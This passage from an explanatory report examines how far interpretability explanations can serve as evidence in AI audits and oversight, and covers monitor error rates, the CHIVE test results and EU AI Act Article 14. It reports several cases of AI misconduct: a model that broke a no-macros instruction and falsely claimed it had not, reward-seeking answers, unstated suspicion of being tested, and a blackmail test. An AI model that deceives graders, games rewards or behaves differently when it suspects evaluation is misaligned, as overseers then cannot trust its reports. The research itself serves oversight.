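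Looks at the same transcript are not independent, so the real figure would be between 1% and 39.5%. If they were independent, a 4% rate per transcript would correspond to about 0.08% per look.

An overseer can require more than one positive result before acting. With the same 1% error rate, the chance of two or more false alarms in 50 checks is 8.9%, and the chance of three or more is 1.4%.

However, a stricter rule also misses more real suspicion. If signs of suspicion are present at only 1% of a response's tokens, a random sample of 50 tokens has a 39.5% chance of including at least one of them and only an 8.9% chance of including two or more. Requiring a second hit then reduces detection exactly as much as it reduces false alarms. Even the rule that requires only one hit in 50 tokens apparently missed suspicion in the blackmail test because it sampled so few tokens.

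The same arithmetic applies to an auditor who tries several layers, questions and tools and then reports the most striking result. A reader can't judge that result without knowing how many others the auditor looked at.

### Corroboration in the Claude Opus 4.6 audit

During the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers used NLAs to suggest hypotheses and then tested them in other ways. For example, the prompt that the model answered in Russian mentioned vodka, an obvious possible cue. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian, so the word was not the cause. The cause was the faulty training data described earlier.

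The rigged code tool example shows how a single description could have misled an overseer. Some descriptions referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer of 491, not before it. An overseer who read just one of these might have seen grounds for stopping a release. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model was registering the conflict with the tool's result and had not planned to deceive anyone. The attribution graph described earlier is consistent with this reading.

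In the later audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the model had instructions to complete a task without macros. It used one anyway and added a line to its script stating that it had not. The NLA descriptions portrayed this line as a trick to mislead whatever was grading the task. The line was plainly false, so an overseer could have acted without the descriptions, which added only a motive.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested a similar motive in a toy setting. They asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number while the system prompt showed a reward for even ones, and it almost always gave an even number. They then edited the NLA's descriptions to mention a penalty instead of a reward and shifted the model's activation accordingly. This shift produced odd answers more often than a random shift did. The result supports the claim that a representation of the reward influenced the answer, but the behavior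 depended on small details of the prompt and did not seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

The evidence for suspicion of being tested is broader but less direct. A language model judged whether each description mentioned a test, and it agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions. This agreement shows that the descriptions were counted consistently, but it doesn't show that they were true. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts showed suspicion, and on 7 of those 10 the model being evaluated never expressed any in writing. Shifting that model's activations toward "this is a test" raised the rate of suspicion on all six evaluations tried, and shifting them the other way lowered it.

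None of this gives an overseer a value for *p*, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have not shown that the measure is calibrated, and they call the any-of-50 rule arbitrary.

Other audits appear to be similarly cautious. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system cards (safety reports published with a model) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the more recent Claude Mythos 5 use interpretability tools on questions with no known answer, and hedge most examples.

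### Conditions for admitting an explanation as evidence

In October 2026, Šekrst and Geld proposed three conditions that a description from an NLA should meet before anyone treats it as evidence:

- Independence: some other check could show the description to be wrong, and the verbalizer's training could not have adapted to that check.
- Reference: the report separates claims that identify an internal state from claims about what the state does.
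- Stakes: the standard of proof rises with the cost of acting on a wrong description.

A good reconstruction score may support only part of an explanation. Suppose a description says that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to rebuild the activation from the list of words alone. If so, a good score supports the list but does not test the claim about softening bad news. Putting the two claims in separate fields would stop a reader from giving both the same credit.

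To meet the condition on independence, Šekrst and Geld suggest editing the claim about what the state does, in the same way that a rabbit rhyme was changed into a mouse rhyme. If the edit leaves the reconstruction unchanged, the score did not support the claim, and the auditor should mark it as unverified. Otherwise, the auditor can test whether the model behaves as the edited claim predicts.

Failing this test would be weak evidence against a claim, because the rhyme edit worked only about half the time even though the NLA had correctly predicted "rabbit". Suppose true claims pass 50% of the time and false ones 5%. A claim that started at 50% probability would rise to 91% if it passed but drop only to 34% if it failed.

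The amount of checking needed depends on the stakes. For exploratory work, Šekrst and Geld think a published error rate and separate fields may be enough. In an audit, a claim about what a state does should pass an intervention test before it enters the record. They would also treat the error rate for claims people can check as a lower bound on the rate for claims nobody can check.

This last proposal works well with the threshold rule. The source text supported 28% of the NLA's claims about named entities. If claims about the model's thinking were right at most that often, one could justify a closer look, which requires 5%, but not halting a release, which requires 75%. That upper limit is an assumption, though. Claims about the model's thinking are harder to verify, but not necessarily wrong more often. They may be closer in reliability to claims about themes, 64% of which the text supported.

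Šekrst and Geld also point to a more serious problem, which is that independent checks are available for ordinary behavior, such as answering in the wrong language, but mostly missing for hidden goals and strategic deception, where overseers most want to use these tools. If so, a description of a hidden goal may never qualify as evidence for a high-stakes decision. An overseer can still use it for a lower-stakes one. In the blackmail case, this could mean rerunning the test with a more realistic scenario instead of throwing out the result.

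### Whether the tools add anything to the transcript

A hypothesis from an interpretability tool is worth less if a reader would have thought of it anyway. Karvonen and colleagues described four odd behaviors from the NLA study, including the switch to Russian, to two older Claude models and asked for the five most likely causes of each. For every behavior, the cause the NLA indicated was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. So a tool may be more useful if it helps an overseer choose between several plausible causes.

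CHIVE finds unexpected behavior in a model's responses and looks for the cause by editing the prompt. In one case, Gemma-3-27B read a piece of code and gave the wrong range for a function whose parameters were called "max" and "min" in 26 of 30 responses. After CHIVE renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in 1 of 30.

Each edit gives a question with a known answer, which is whether the edit changed the behavior. An edit counted as changing the behavior if the behavior's frequency moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if the frequency moved by 15 or less. Karvonen and colleagues left out the cases in between. A second language model, the predictor, read the transcript and the proposed edit and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behavior. Some predictors could also use one of three tools up to five times. The table gives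 the predictors' AUROC on 1,294 questions about Gemma-3-27B.

| Tool | GPT-5.5 as predictor | Gemini-3.1-Pro as predictor | Opus 4.8 as predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (transcript only) | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| Activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| NLA | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two made Gemini considerably worse. The tools also didn't help on a second model, Qwen3-8B. For Opus 4.8, the AUROC stayed within −0.012 to +0.004 of its no-tool value when the number of consultations or the tokens per consultation changed.

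With the NLA, Opus 4.8 changed its verdict on about 170 of the 1,294 questions. By the study's figures, only about 40% of those changes corrected a mistake, and the rest introduced one. Most of the changes were toward "this edit won't matter", which raised accuracy from 74% to 81% on edits that had no effect and lowered it from 73% to 63% on edits that had one.

One of the bad changes involved a request about goals on the streaming site Twitch. The user didn't name a channel, and Gemma filled in "xqc", a famous streamer's name that it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor concluded that Gemma was thinking of one. It lowered its probability that changing the default would matter from 0.56 to 0.32, but changing the default eliminated the behavior.

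The descriptions in this case were relevant to the topic but did not mention the cause, which seems typical. Among 479 questions where the edit mattered, the NLA descriptions explicitly included the causal link for only 3. Looser hints appeared for 47% of these questions, but also for 30% of the questions where the edit had no effect, and they added almost nothing to what the predictor could already infer from the transcript.

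These results conflict with earlier successes on models in which researchers had planted a hidden behavior. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that auditing agents with an NLA could identify the root cause of one such model's misbehavior without access to its training data. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted behavior is easier to find because it shows up in the activations as content absent from the prompt. Natural behavior is usually caused by something in the prompt, so its cause doesn't stand out. If this is right, an overseer can learn little from a tool's record on planted behavior about how far to trust it on an ordinary transcript. Failures on planted behavior would still be informative. *Pando* (2026), a benchmark of models trained to follow hidden decision rules, argues that methods which struggle in such a favorable setting are unlikely to succeed in real audits.

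The predictors in the CHIVE test could read activations but not change them, so the test doesn't cover interventions like those used to check attribution graphs. The test also concerns which part of a prompt caused a behavior, whereas the sentence in the blackmail case is a claim that a suspicion was present. A tool might be better at detecting a state than at tracing its effects.

For questions about causes, an overseer can often do better by editing the prompt and running the model again. A full CHIVE investigation cost about $1.90 in fees, excluding the cost of running the model under study. At that price, investigating all 409 flags in the earlier example would cost less than $800. This doesn't work when no edit can isolate the suspected cause, such as a model's unspoken suspicion that it is being tested.

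### How people use uncertain explanations

Even a good reliability estimate helps only if people make better decisions with it. Wang, Zhang and Lim (2021), in *Show or Suppress?*, studied this with a system that scored wines from 0 to 100 using five chemical measurements. Participants saw how much each measurement contributed to the score and decided whether to accept the wine. Because some measurements were imprecise, their contributions were uncertain. One version of the system displayed this uncertainty. Another suppressed it by shrinking the contributions of imprecise measurements and giving more weight to the others.

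The analysis covered 131 people recruited online, each of whom judged 15 wines with each of two versions. Displaying the uncertainty slowed people from 15.3 seconds per wine with the ordinary explanation to 18.3, but did not significantly change their trust or the number of correct decisions (12.0 compared with 12.6). Suppressing the uncertainty raised the number of correct decisions to about 13.9, although the paper is inconsistent about whether this gain was significant. Suppression also clearly raised trust, from slightly above "slightly agree" to almost "agree".

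Interviews with 12 other people suggest why displaying uncertainty helped so little. Participants drew different conclusions from the same kind of information. One became more confident about rejecting a wine because its score could be much lower than shown. Another already believed that a low level of vinegar taint should have counted in the wine's favor, and she used the interval to justify raising her estimate by the full width of the error bar.

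Suppression would be risky for someone overseeing an AI system. For one wine, it reduced the contribution of alcohol from −6.1 to −0.1. A participant found this hard to reconcile with the wine's alcohol reading, which was far from that of a good wine. If the original model relied on alcohol, an overseer who saw only the second number would miss the main reason for the low score. Participants could switch between the two versions, which reduces this risk.

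Wang and colleagues did not test whether people can use an uncertainty display to spot a wrong explanation, which is the main question for an overseer. They deliberately used a system that was accurate throughout, so more trust could only help. The uncertainty in their study came from the measurements, not from the explanation method.

Some evidence suggests that people struggle to spot a misleading explanation unaided. In *How do I fool you?* (2019), 41 domain experts judged whether they would trust a model after seeing an explanation of it. When they could see how the model worked, most found it untrustworthy because it used race and gender. When an explanation left out those two features, they were very likely to trust the same model.

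Newer work measures what people do instead of what they report. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) tested counterfactual explanations, which describe how an input would have to change for the output to change. Explanations that gave a range of values made people rely on the system more than no explanation did, while the increase for explanations with a single value was not statistically significant. The effect of the ranges disappeared when the researchers hid key features. Relying on a system more helps only when the system is right. To find out whether reliability estimates help, researchers would need to show people a mix of right and wrong explanations, with and without the estimates, and compare how often they accept the wrong ones.

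### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that score loan applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. As *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) summarizes, overseers should understand what a system can and can't do. The European Commission's *Article 14* page adds that they should stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. They should also be able to override or stop the system, and to interpret its output correctly, "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available".

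As of December 2026, these requirements do not yet apply. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 14* page, they start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products under Annex I, such as medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the requirements to these dates, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. *AI Act*, a European Parliament briefing updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by then and that the others were still in development.

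Article 14 does not require a reliability estimate for each explanation, but correct interpretation arguably sometimes depends on one. For instance, a bank employee who sees a single SHAP explanation of Alice's loan denial will probably misread it without knowing that a second run gives three different reasons. The remaining standards could settle whether providers have to report this kind of instability. They would matter because the Act presumes that a system that conforms to them meets the corresponding requirements. They would not directly govern audits like the one of Claude Opus 4.6, since the Act regulates general-purpose models in a separate chapter.
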